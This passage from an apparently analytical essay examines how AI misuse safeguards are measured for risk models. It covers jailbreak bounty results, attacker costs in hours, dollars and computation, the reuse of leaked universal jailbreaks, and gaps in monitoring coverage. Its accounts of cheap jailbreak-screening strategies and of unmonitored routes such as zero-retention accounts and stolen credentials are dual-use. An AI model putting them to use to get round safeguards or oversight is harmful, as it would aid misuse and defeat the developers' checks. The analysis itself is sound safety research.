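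| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attack on the production version, no jailbreak got all eight questions answered at half the detail of the unguarded model. But its vulnerability rate per 1,000 queries is based on only one vulnerability. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The result suggests an improvement but doesn't establish one, and Anthropic also changed the questions and payment terms during the series.

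For the two-stage version, the paid programme found no jailbreak that got every question answered in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme's failure to find a jailbreak is therefore much stronger evidence about attackers like its participants than about better-equipped ones.

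Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from a year earlier, but the earlier figure came from a different sample and different rules. They measured the previous generation at 0.073%, so on a like-for-like basis the rate fell by about a third.

### The price in refused harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate should be reported alongside how often the model refuses legitimate questions. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, pairs each of 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for risk and 22 for refusing harmless prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 for risk and almost zero for needless refusals. OpenAI's o1 scored 22 for risk and only 5 for needless refusals, so the two scores did not simply trade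 off. These models are now old, but a current attack success rate is just as hard to interpret without the rate of needless refusals.

Refusals of harmless requests matter in a misuse model because they can lead a developer to change the safeguard's settings, although they don't add to the modeled losses. If students and chemists complain and the developer loosens a classifier, the attack success rate measured at the old setting no longer applies, even though the safeguard keeps its name. The pressure to loosen it may be stronger than the average refusal rate suggests, because needless refusals cluster in particular subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

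### Whether a jailbroken answer is as useful

An attack success rate usually counts any detailed, on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it is correct. If jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, the rate overstates the help that gets through. Nikolić and colleagues reported such a loss in 2025 and called it the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues measured it on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the first jailbreak and about 15% under the second.

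The evidence for multiplying the success rate by a quality factor to account for this loss has weakened. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Zhu and colleagues found in 2026 that the loss disappears as models become more capable, and concludes that nobody can rely on it for safety. Even on Claude Opus 4, the loss varied greatly between the two jailbreaks, and an attacker would choose the one with the smaller loss. I would set the quality factor at 1 for a leading model unless a tester had measured a loss on that model under the best known attack.

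### Which success rates a risk model could use

The modifier should be the attack success rate on the safeguarded model divided by the success rate of the same attacks on an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty participants' attempts against several versions of Claude. The version with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had altered the questions to get past the safeguards. Refusal training lowered the rate to 14%, and adding the two classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Using 14% directly as the modifier would imply that refusal training stopped 86% of the harmful answers, when it stopped about an eighth. With refusal training and the classifiers together, the rate was about 3% of the unguarded model's.

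*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article published by FAR.AI, also argues that companies should test models both before and after adding safeguards, because a model can look safe merely for lack of dangerous knowledge. In its small illustration with older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests. But Gemini correctly answered about 45% of a set of chemistry knowledge questions and o1 at least 70%, so o1 would have more knowledge to reveal if their safeguards failed.

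An attack success rate is a share of requests, and a risk model has to convert it into a share of attackers. Suppose that a project needs answers to ten questions and the success rate is 20%. If success on each question is independent, about one attacker in ten million gets all ten answers. The success rate would also be 20% if a fifth of attackers had a universal jailbreak and the rest got no answers, but then one attacker in five would get all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate that their classifiers could cut the help available for long projects by several orders of magnitude, but their calculation treats the steps as independent, and they present it only as an illustration.

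The more useful figure is the share of attackers who get nearly everything the scenario requires within the time and number of tries available to them. Anthropic's bounty programme for the prototype comes close to measuring it. None of the 183 active participants succeeded, which would put the share below about 1.6% with 95% confidence if they were a random sample of the attackers in the risk model. They were not a random sample, and the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the figure does not apply to any product that people could buy.

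Attack success rates from fixed attack lists are still useful when they are high. If low-effort, publicly known attacks get most requests answered, a modeller has good reason to assume that the safeguard reduces risk little or not at all. A low rate on the same list is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because the list doesn't test attacks adapted to it. FAR.AI similarly says that failing its own standard shows that a model's safeguards fall short of the state of the art, but that passing does not show that the model is secure.

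Any rate that passes these tests applies to one domain and one version of the system. FAR.AI's hand-picked attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model did no better and sometimes did worse. A modeller who applied the biology result to cyberattacks would be making the same mistake as one who credited heavy roof tiles with protecting a building in an earthquake.

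## What does it cost to break a safeguard?

An attack success rate is one point on a curve, and it doesn't show how often attacks would succeed if the attacker had ten times as many tries. Engineers can draw the whole curve for a building because they know to put wind speed on the horizontal axis for a hurricane and ground shaking for an earthquake. For a safeguard, the best match is attacker effort, so the effort needed to break it is the closest equivalent to a building's structural strength.

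If x in the fragility formula for the concrete frames stands for hours of attack instead of ground shaking, the median capacity θ is the number of hours after which half of all attackers have got through. A one-hour test gives the same result, zero successful attacks, for a safeguard that usually fails after 2 hours and one that usually fails after 200. There is some evidence that safeguards weaken gradually. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the AI safety startup Gray Swan found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but it gives no figures.

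The earthquake analogy is loose in one respect, because attackers, unlike earthquakes, decide how much to spend, learn from failed attempts and stop once they succeed. So a misuse modeller needs the number of attackers with each budget, where a property modeller would use the annual rate of each level of shaking. Cost to break gives only the safeguard's capacity, and researchers have measured it in several units that don't convert neatly into one another.

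### Expert hours

The simplest way to measure how hard a safeguard is to break is to time skilled people trying to break it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, uses this method with developers' cooperation. Timing ends when the testers have a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so a stray harmful answer isn't enough.

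The institute's testers needed 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and over 7 hours to break those of another system released six months later. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gave two more comparisons in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

| What differs | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
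| One system, other harms against biological misuse | 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 |
| Recent systems from different providers | 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |

The effort needed to break a safeguard differs nearly as much between two subjects on one model as between two generations of safeguard. A modifier derived from the biological figure would therefore be badly wrong for, say, fraud on the same model.

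The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between an AI model's general capability and how hard it is to break. In attacks from a public competition, a model's score on a standard test of difficult science questions explained about 10% of the variation in its robustness. Davies attributes the real gains in robustness to targeted investment by companies, for instance in separate classifiers. Risk modellers therefore can't fall back on capability the way a property modeller who knows little about a house can fall back on its year of construction. Somebody has to test each system, or at least find out what its developer built around it.

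Expert hours capture skill and judgement, which most would-be attackers probably lack. But Davies himself calls them a "pretty rough metric", and one of their serious weaknesses is the small number of observations. If each published figure is a single timed break, as it appears to be, it is very weak evidence about the average. Assuming the testers had the same chance of success in every hour, one break at 7 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from about 2 to about 275 hours. On the same assumption, the fortyfold ratio could be anything from barely above 1 to over 1,500. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because the testers broke the first system with an attack that was already public and had to invent a new one for the second. Even so, a fragility curve needs a spread as well as a median, and one time per system gives no estimate of the spread.

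The figures also depend on the tester's skill. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts but doesn't estimate how much longer. Its experts also keep improving. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. An unchanged safeguard would therefore appear weaker in tests each year, and one that took 7 hours to break in 2025 may be stronger than one that took 7 hours in 2024.

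Hours are even harder to interpret when attacks are automated, because human time can fall sharply while the attacker spends more on queries. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. All the hours in the table come from earlier tests.

### Dollars

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, gives a dollar cost for that kind of search. It contains two different dollar measures, which are easy to confuse.

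The simpler measure is the average cost per universal jailbreak. FAR.AI ran its 1,000 random combinations of known techniques against each model and divided the money spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The average was about $58 for Grok 4.5, with 63 jailbreaks, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 18, which implies total search costs of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. This average is relevant to someone collecting jailbreaks in bulk, but a real attacker needs only one and wants to know that it is reliable before depending on it.

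FAR.AI therefore also estimates the expected cost to an attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak. This attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and works through the candidates in random order. He tries each on 8 harmful requests in the domain and drops it if fewer than half work. He runs the survivors on more requests, up to 103 in total, and stops at the first that succeeds on at least 75%. The number 103 comes from a standard power calculation: it is enough to accept a jailbreak with a true success rate of 85% four times out of five, while accepting one at 75% only one time in twenty. In outline:

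cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

As an invented example, suppose that an attempt costs 5 cents, that 20 of 1,000 candidates are reliable, and that a tenth of all candidates survive the quick screen. The attacker makes 8 attempts on every candidate and another 95 on each survivor, an average of 17.5 per candidate. He tests about 50 candidates to find a reliable one, so he spends about $44 (0.05 × 50 × 17.5). An attacker who skips the screen and makes all 103 attempts on each candidate spends about $258.

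FAR.AI's real results show a gap of similar size:

| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average spend per jailbreak found, all domains together | $58 | $278 |
| Expected cost to a screening attacker, chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Expected cost to a screening attacker, cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Expected cost to a blind attacker, chemical | $719 | $3,300 |

The two measures can rank a model's domains differently. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok 4.5's cheapest domain, at an average of $24 per jailbreak. For the screening attacker, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 broke. That could happen if its cyber jailbreaks were numerous but much alike, or if many cyber candidates passed the quick screen and then failed the long test, since the formula includes the cost of both steps. The announcement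 also claims that $58 bought an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report supports a narrower claim, that each of the 63 jailbreaks was universal in at least one domain and none was universal in biology.

FAR.AI raises its cost estimate when the successful jailbreaks are similar, reasoning that if they are all variations on one idea, the model has one real weakness and the raw count exaggerates its exposure. It measures how many components the successful candidates share and multiplies the cost by a redundancy factor, which is 1 when they have nothing distinctive in common. If the 20 reliable jailbreaks in the invented example were equally good, and any two had half of their combined components in common, the factor would be 10.5, and the expected cost would rise from $44 to about $460.

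I find this adjustment doubtful as an estimate of what the attacker pays.

Someone drawing at random from this pool would find a jailbreak just as quickly whether the 20 in it were near-copies or unrelated, so the cost would still be $44. Similarity matters more for the developer, who might fix all 20 near-copies with one change, and for judging whether a different pool would give the same result.

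FAR.AI also varied its assumptions about the attacker. Across the five domains, the median cost of breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards ranged from $122 with a 3-request screen to $925 with no screen, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it ranged from $285 to $3,300. The order of the models never changed, but a vulnerability modifier also depends on the size of the gap between them. Gemini was between 2.3 and 3.6 times as expensive to break as Grok in these runs, and 4.8 times as expensive when measured by average spend. The safeguards were the same throughout, so the variation in this ratio comes entirely from the choice of attacker and measure.

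The price per attempt comes from the developer's price list, so a developer that halved its prices would halve the measured cost without changing the safeguard. The formula leaves out the cost of building the toolkit, the attacker's time, and any accounts the developer closes along the way. It also leaves out skill, which can replace money. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 random candidates were universal, compared with 231 of the 500 that an experienced tester assembled by hand. On average, that tester would need about two candidates to find a universal one, while a random search would need more than fifty. FAR.AI acknowledges that its dollar figures are a relative measure of difficulty for people without its tools.

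These prices also go out of date quickly. iAfrica has since reported test results for Grok 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2, successors to two of the models that FAR.AI priced in July.

### When the safeguard holds

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain, and none for the two weaker models in biology. For these 12 of its 20 combinations of model and domain, the *AI Security Leaderboard* gives the expected cost as ">$14.2k". This result is censored, so the expected cost could be slightly above $14.2k or many times higher.

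The bound uses a rule of thumb for estimating the rate of an event that has not been observed. If 1,000 random candidates include no success, the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because at that rate 1,000 candidates would include no success only 5% of the time. An attacker facing a rate of 3 in 1,000 would try about 333 candidates on average, so the cost of 333 tries is a lower bound on the expected cost.

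That is a bound on the average cost, so an individual attacker may spend less. At a success rate of exactly 3 in 1,000, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within their first 100 candidates, at less than a third of the expected cost. FAR.AI therefore overstates the bound when it says that an attacker "will have to spend at least" the stated sum if a jailbreak exists.

FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for every model and domain where no safeguard broke, and for both the blind and the screening attacker. Against a strong safeguard, the screening attacker would abandon nearly every candidate after 8 attempts while the blind one made 103, so the formula alone should put their bounds about a factor of 13 apart. The figure looks more like a common ceiling than a measurement of each safeguard. A modeller who entered it as the cost in each case would be treating Grok 4.5's biology safeguards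 as exactly as strong as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, when all they have in common is that the same test failed to break them.

The bound also doesn't apply to other ways of searching. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which it says can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025. An attacker will use whichever method is cheapest for him, and that method could cost less than the bound. Even taken at face value, $14,200 is less than half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allowed their hypothetical novices.

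### Computation

Cryptographers rate a cipher by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the same idea to language models by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those that run the target model, any helper model and the judge. Unlike a dollar figure, this count doesn't change with the developer's prices or the attacker's hardware.

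They then plot the share of harmful requests answered against the average computation spent per request. The result, a risk-compute curve, looks much like a fragility curve, and the computation at which the share reaches one half corresponds to the median capacity. (It is the point at which half of the requests have succeeded. That need not be the point at which half of the attackers have what they want.)

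Their most useful result for a modeller compares a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, with a version given extra safety training. They tried three attacks on each model. One needs a copy of the model's weights, and the other two work through ordinary queries. The table gives the computation needed to reach 50% success, in trillions of operations.

| Model | Attack using the weights | More expensive query attack | Cheaper query attack |
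|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | never reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Safety training raised the cost of both query attacks, by 43% and 16%, but it made the model more vulnerable to the attack that uses the weights. When that test ended, the safety-trained model had answered 67% of the requests and the original model only 36%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between this attack and the ones used in safety training. Neither model is stronger against every attack. A building can likewise be stronger against wind and weaker against earthquakes, but there the modeller knows which peril is coming. An attacker chooses the method, so the figure that matters is the lowest cost among the attacks available to him. Users of a hosted model can't access its weights, so the first column doesn't apply to them, but it does apply to someone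 who has downloaded a copy.

The curves can also cross. Under the more compute-intensive query attack, the original model held up better when attackers used little computation, and the safety-trained model held up better when they used more. A single median hides this. A modeller who treated the ratio of the two medians as a shift along the effort axis would wrongly conclude that safety training helped against low-effort attackers.

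Differences in model size can also distort comparisons of safeguard strength. The attack using the weights took 20 trillion operations on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 400 trillion on the 7-billion-parameter version. Most of this twentyfold increase reflects size, because the number of operations is roughly proportional to the model's size and the larger model is 14 times as big. That leaves a factor of only about 1.4 for greater resistance. The query attack needs less computation, and its total rose less than threefold.

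The models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the attacks were light, with at most 10 queries per request and no adaptation to particular defences. "Never reached" therefore means not reached within 10 queries, which is another censored result. The most demanding attack took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about 1 to 3 minutes each. So little computation would deter nobody. An attacker's main obstacles would be skill, time and the risk of detection, which an operation count does not measure. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that the count is a theoretical proxy for effort. It is a good unit for comparing attacks in a laboratory, but I would not use it alone to estimate how many people a safeguard stops.

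### Bounties

When someone claims a prize for breaking a developer's safeguards, the developer learns that at least one person found the attempt worthwhile at that reward. The prize is therefore a rough upper limit on what the work cost that person. The true cost may be higher, though, because some participants also want the reputation, the access or the fun, and would work for less than their time is worth.

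It is harder to infer the cost of a jailbreak from an unclaimed prize. Nobody won the prize of up to $15,000 that Anthropic offered in the first test of its classifiers, described by Sharma and colleagues. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it between them. If their time was worth $50 an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, they put in about $236,000 of effort, nearly 16 times the prize. Their combined effort could exceed the prize because each participant was gambling on winning it, so the hours they spent are better evidence of a jailbreak's cost than the size of the prize.

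The rule used for FAR.AI's candidates also works for hours. If the chance of success per hour is constant, having no full success in 4,720 hours puts the average time to a success above about 1,570 hours at 95% confidence. With 3,200 hours, the low end of the estimate, the average is above about 1,070. These bounds come from a prototype too strict for real use, and they treat everyone's hours as interchangeable. A hundred people who each spend an afternoon are unlikely to achieve what one specialist would in the same total time. This is part of the reason the bounds are so far above the 7 hours that a professional team needed for a different system.

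When a bounty draws no reports, someone may also have found a jailbreak and kept it, or sold it for more than the prize. Reporting a jailbreak lets the developer fix the flaw, which makes the jailbreak worthless to a criminal buyer, who needs it to keep working. A bounty therefore measures how much people will accept to give up a jailbreak. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's figures instead measure how hard an attack is to find, and are not a price anyone would pay on a market.

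### Finding a jailbreak and reusing one

Hours, dollars, computation and prizes all measure what it takes to discover a jailbreak, not what it takes to reuse one. Once one person has found a universal jailbreak and written it down, others may be able to use it with a few queries. This distinction doesn't arise for buildings, because a storm that tears off one roof doesn't make the next roof any weaker.

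In the UK institute's best-known comparison, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack on the first system, while developing a new attack on the second took 7 hours. Much of the fortyfold difference may therefore come from reusing an attack rather than discovering one. If the second jailbreak had leaked and the developer had done nothing, breaking the second system might also have taken 10 minutes.

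Suppose a safeguard costs $14,200 to break and 1,000 would-be attackers are each willing to spend $200. Almost all of them would fail if they worked separately, but if they split the cost, each would pay only $14.20. If one enthusiast with more money published the jailbreak for free, the safeguard would stop none of them until the developer fixed it. The budget to compare with the cost of breaking the safeguard is therefore that of the best-equipped person likely to share a jailbreak, which may be far larger than a typical criminal's.

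Reusing a jailbreak sometimes takes extra work. FAR.AI expects attacks copied word for word from public sources to work less well, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so it adapted the underlying mechanisms instead. Anyone reusing an old jailbreak may have to do the same. Jailbreaks also transfer unevenly between models. In one experiment by Ehghaghi and colleagues, an attack developed on a small open-weight model got a larger one to answer only 15% of requests. FAR.AI's handmade combinations, which the tester had not tuned to any model, included hundreds of universal jailbreaks for each of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker may therefore be able to use the results of one search against several weakly protected models.

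The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately, each from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum advises against relying on the draft while it takes comments, but the separation is still useful to a modeller. The difficulty of discovery affects how long a safeguard is likely to hold before somebody first breaks it. The difficulty of reuse affects how many people get through after that, and it depends on how quickly the developer notices and repairs the hole as well as on the safeguard's original strength.

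## How much protection does monitoring add, and how should its coverage be counted?

Once a jailbreak circulates, refusals and classifiers may do little to stop people who copy it. The main remaining protection is that the developer may notice the misuse and act in time. A test that only records which harmful questions a model answers does not measure this protection.

Developers use "monitoring" to mean both real-time blocking by classifiers and later detection from usage records. Anthropic lists offline monitoring as a separate layer from its classifiers, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, does the same with "offline detection and threat disruption". The attack success rate and the cost to break already reflect real-time blocking, so only later detection needs its own modifier. A modeller who also credits a blocking classifier under that modifier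 counts it twice.

Detecting misuse prevents harm only if someone responds. A ban cuts off further help, so it works only while the misuser still needs the model. A report to the police can prevent the harm even after the model has given them every answer they wanted. Patching the vulnerability doesn't undo the help they already received, but it stops others from exploiting it.

Failed attempts also leave evidence, so someone who needs a hundred tries to get an answer gives the developer a hundred chances to notice. Someone who already has a reliable jailbreak gives the developer very few, so monitoring is probably weakest against the same people that blocking fails to stop.

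### Seen, recognised and stopped in time

The protection from monitoring depends on the share of use it covers, the chance that it detects misuse within that share, and the chance that the response comes before the harm. A developer that logs every conversation gets little protection if it detects almost no misuse in the logs, or if it detects misuse reliably but reads the alerts too late to prevent harm.

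In a hypothetical case, a misuser's project needs 50 harmful requests. The developer's monitoring covers 70% of use and has a 5% chance of recognising each harmful request it covers. If the uncovered 30% is spread at random over requests, each request has a 3.5% chance of being detected (0.7 × 0.05). The chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.965⁵⁰, or about 83%.

Now suppose the monitoring covers all activity on 70% of accounts and none on the others. It catches a misuser on a monitored account with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, about 92%, and never catches one on an unmonitored account. The average probability of catching a misuser is therefore about 65%. A misuser who knows which accounts are unmonitored, and can always use one, runs no risk of being caught by the monitoring.

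| Requests in the project | Gaps fall at random on requests | Whole accounts or routes go unseen | Misuser always picks an unseen route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 30% | 28% | 0% |
| 50 | 83% | 65% | 0% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 70% | 0% |

A long project is almost certain to be detected if monitoring misses requests at random, but if it misses 30% of accounts entirely, the chance of detection can never exceed 70%, however long the project lasts. In that case, quadrupling the detector's chance of recognition to 20% per request raises the chance of detection only from 65% to 70%, whereas extending coverage from 70% to 90% of accounts raises it to 83%. A developer's report of "70% coverage" is therefore of little use to a modeller unless it also states which routes make up the other 30% and who can access them.

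These figures assume that the detector has an independent 5% chance of catching each request. Real detectors probably recognise some kinds of misuse well and others hardly at all. If half of the misusers face a 10% chance of detection per request and the other half face none, the average is still 5%, but the chance of catching someone in the account version falls from 65% to 35%. The same problem arises when a success rate per request is converted into a share of attackers.

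Delay lowers the figure further. Suppose the misuser sends five requests a week for ten weeks and can do the harm as soon as he has the last answer. If the developer takes two weeks to get from a flag to a ban, only flags on the first 40 requests help, and the 65% falls to 61%. With a five-week delay, it falls to 51%. If he sends all 50 requests within ten days, bans that take two weeks give no protection.

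The assumed length of an attacker's project therefore matters as much as the speed of the developer's response. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers an AI agent that browses the web and runs code, assumes an attacker would probe the model for weeks or months before he could cause biological harm. Clymer and colleagues count only projects of more than two weeks as misuse attempts, and give their hypothetical developer a month, a figure they call arbitrary, to correct a deployment that is becoming too dangerous. In their simulation, which used example parameters, the risk passed the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough.

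### What developers can look back over

OpenAI claims in its system card that the real-time protections for one product, an agent, apply to 100% of its traffic. They scan the user's messages, the calls to outside tools and the final answers. The 100% figure is for blocking. OpenAI also scans the agent's conversations for violations and has biothreat experts among its reviewers, but it doesn't report what share of traffic this later check covers.

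Reviewing past activity requires records, and some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps none, an arrangement usually called zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction individually, although some serious risks only become visible across several. Someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests is hard to catch this way.

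Anthropic responded by withdrawing the option for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026 it has kept prompts and answers for 30 days on what it calls covered models, initially Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and data extortion campaigns can only be detected when its classifiers can analyze many requests together. The rule also applies to customers who use the models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds, which would otherwise be a gap. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the stored data stays with the cloud provider.

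The rule has exceptions. Customers with zero retention can keep it on Anthropic's other models, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption that lets eligible organisations use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications. Real-time classifiers still screen that traffic. The exemption is meant to last until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready. That system keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls, and automated systems search a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the flags go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

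OpenAI keeps records of API use for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can keep their content out of these records, but OpenAI makes them responsible for their own users' conduct. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's interactions without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule, but Anthropic's customer-held storage has since brought the two companies closer together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's scheme doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, where zero retention never applied.

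| Route | Records available for looking back | Who receives a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Covered Claude models, standard terms | 30 days of prompts and answers | Anthropic |
| Covered Claude models, temporary exemption | None | Anthropic, from real-time checks only |
| Covered Claude models, customer-held storage (arriving in phases) | A rolling window | The customer |
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Up to 30 days | OpenAI |
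| OpenAI API, zero retention | None | OpenAI, from checks on single interactions |
| OpenAI API, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Related interactions, in the customer's storage | OpenAI, without the content; the customer, with it |

Use counts as covered only if a system monitors it and someone can act on it, so the last column matters too. If someone steals a bank's credentials, the bank's security team may be better placed than Anthropic to notice and cut off access. But if the misuser controls the customer account, a flag sent to the customer goes to the misuser. Developers can reduce that danger by choosing carefully who gets these terms, and the customers Anthropic names are mostly large, regulated firms.

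A 30-day window also limits which requests the monitoring can connect. In the ten-week project above, the window never holds more than about 21 of the 50 requests, unless an early flag leads the developer to keep them longer.

OpenAI may not have full records of agents that use tools. It doesn't offer zero retention on its Agents API, so it has records there to search. But customers can have zero retention on the Responses API, which can also call outside tools. Data an agent sends to another company's service falls under that company's retention policy, so OpenAI's records may not show what happened there.

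Internal use is harder to assess. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all internal use of GPT-6 Astra and adds extra monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools. Both kinds of monitoring are meant to catch unauthorised actions by the model, so neither can be counted as coverage of misuse by an employee or a customer.

None of these documents gives the share of traffic on each route, which a modeller would need for an overall percentage. But misusers don't choose routes in proportion to ordinary traffic, so it matters more how hard each unseen route is to enter. OpenAI has to approve a customer for zero retention, so a criminal can't simply select it at sign-up. He might still reach the model through an application that an approved customer has built, or with stolen credentials. The zero in the last column of the detection table is realistic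 only if at least one such way in is easy.

### Detection rates, false alarms and response times

OpenAI's system card reports recall and precision for the agent's two biological monitors. Recall is the share of relevant conversations that a monitor catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, with 96% recall and 74% precision. A slower reasoning model then identifies which of those contain dangerous help, with 84% recall and 65% precision.

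If both recall figures held for the same conversations, and the monitors' errors were independent, the pair would catch about 80% of the dangerous ones (0.96 × 0.838). But OpenAI scored the classifier on a sample resembling real traffic, with machine-made labels, and tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard cases labelled by biology experts, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The reasoning model's recall may be higher on ordinary misuse and lower on jailbreaks that nobody at OpenAI has seen. Both figures also describe the system that blocks answers, so a modeller can't use 80% as the chance that a later review catches someone.

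Precision on a test set is an even poorer guide to false alarms in real use, because it depends on how much misuse the set contains. Suppose 1 in 1,000 biology conversations is dangerous, and a monitor catches 84% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 1,000 conversations, it would raise about 11 flags, about 10 of them false. Someone has to sort through the flags, which adds to the delay before a ban. Anthropic's customers told the company that a human reviewer still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, but that the reviewer should be on the customer's own staff.

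False alarms also build up over time. A legitimate user who sends 1,000 requests a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, has a 63% chance of at least one. A developer that banned users after one flag would lose many honest customers, so it has to wait for several, which gives misusers more time. OpenAI similarly limits access to its strongest cyber models when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, and warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that it may occasionally flag legitimate security work. It publishes neither the thresholds nor the false-alarm rate.

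Response times are missing too. *Path to Astra* mentions a round-the-clock rapid-response programme, but not how long it takes to act. In the system card, OpenAI claims that its enforcement will detect and respond to harmful help that slips through before it leads to severe harm, but gives no time for that either. No developer appears to have published the share of real misusers its monitoring catches, or the usual time from first flag to ban. A modeller has to guess both of these figures, but can find out a good deal about which routes a developer can see.

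### Turning a ban into time

A ban only delays a misuser who can open another account, so its effect can be expressed as the time he needs to get back in, in the same unit as expert hours. Clymer and colleagues add this time to a tester's score instead of closing the account, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would become more erratic.

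The size of the penalty depends on how long a separate team takes to get new accounts. Since the team can't break the law, experts adjust the result to account for illegal methods, such as using a stolen identity. The developer needs to do this measurement and adjustment only once for a given set of identity checks.

Suppose testers working through the 50-request project would have been banned after every 12 requests, and the separate team needs five days to get a working new account. At one request a day, the project would take 50 days without bans. Four bans add 20 days, for a total of 70. Someone who gives up after 50 days completes only 36 requests. On an unmonitored route there are no bans, so the project still takes 50 days.

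The main test also yields the number of requests a skilled person makes before the system would ban them, a figure developers don't publish. That number would directly measure the detection rate, at least for people like the testers.

Five days would be too high if the misuser can use somebody else's access. Anthropic reports that some of the attempted misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and a person who can buy these does not have to pass an identity check. The figure would also be wrong for people who reach the model through another company's application. OpenAI may know these users only by identifiers that the company supplies, and it warns that blocking an identifier works only if the company stops the same person from opening a new account. The separate team would have to test each application's sign-up process, because OpenAI's own checks are not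 part of it. If a company supplies no identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, which gives the company a strong reason to watch its own users.

Some restrictions expire automatically. OpenAI's documentation gives a seven-day period for its cyber checks, so a misuser who waits it out loses about a week each time unless the penalty grows. OpenAI also says it may notify the police in egregious cases of biological misuse. An arrest ends the project, so a modeller should enter it as a separate chance that the attempt stops altogether rather than as added days.

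## How does a measured safeguard become a number in the model?

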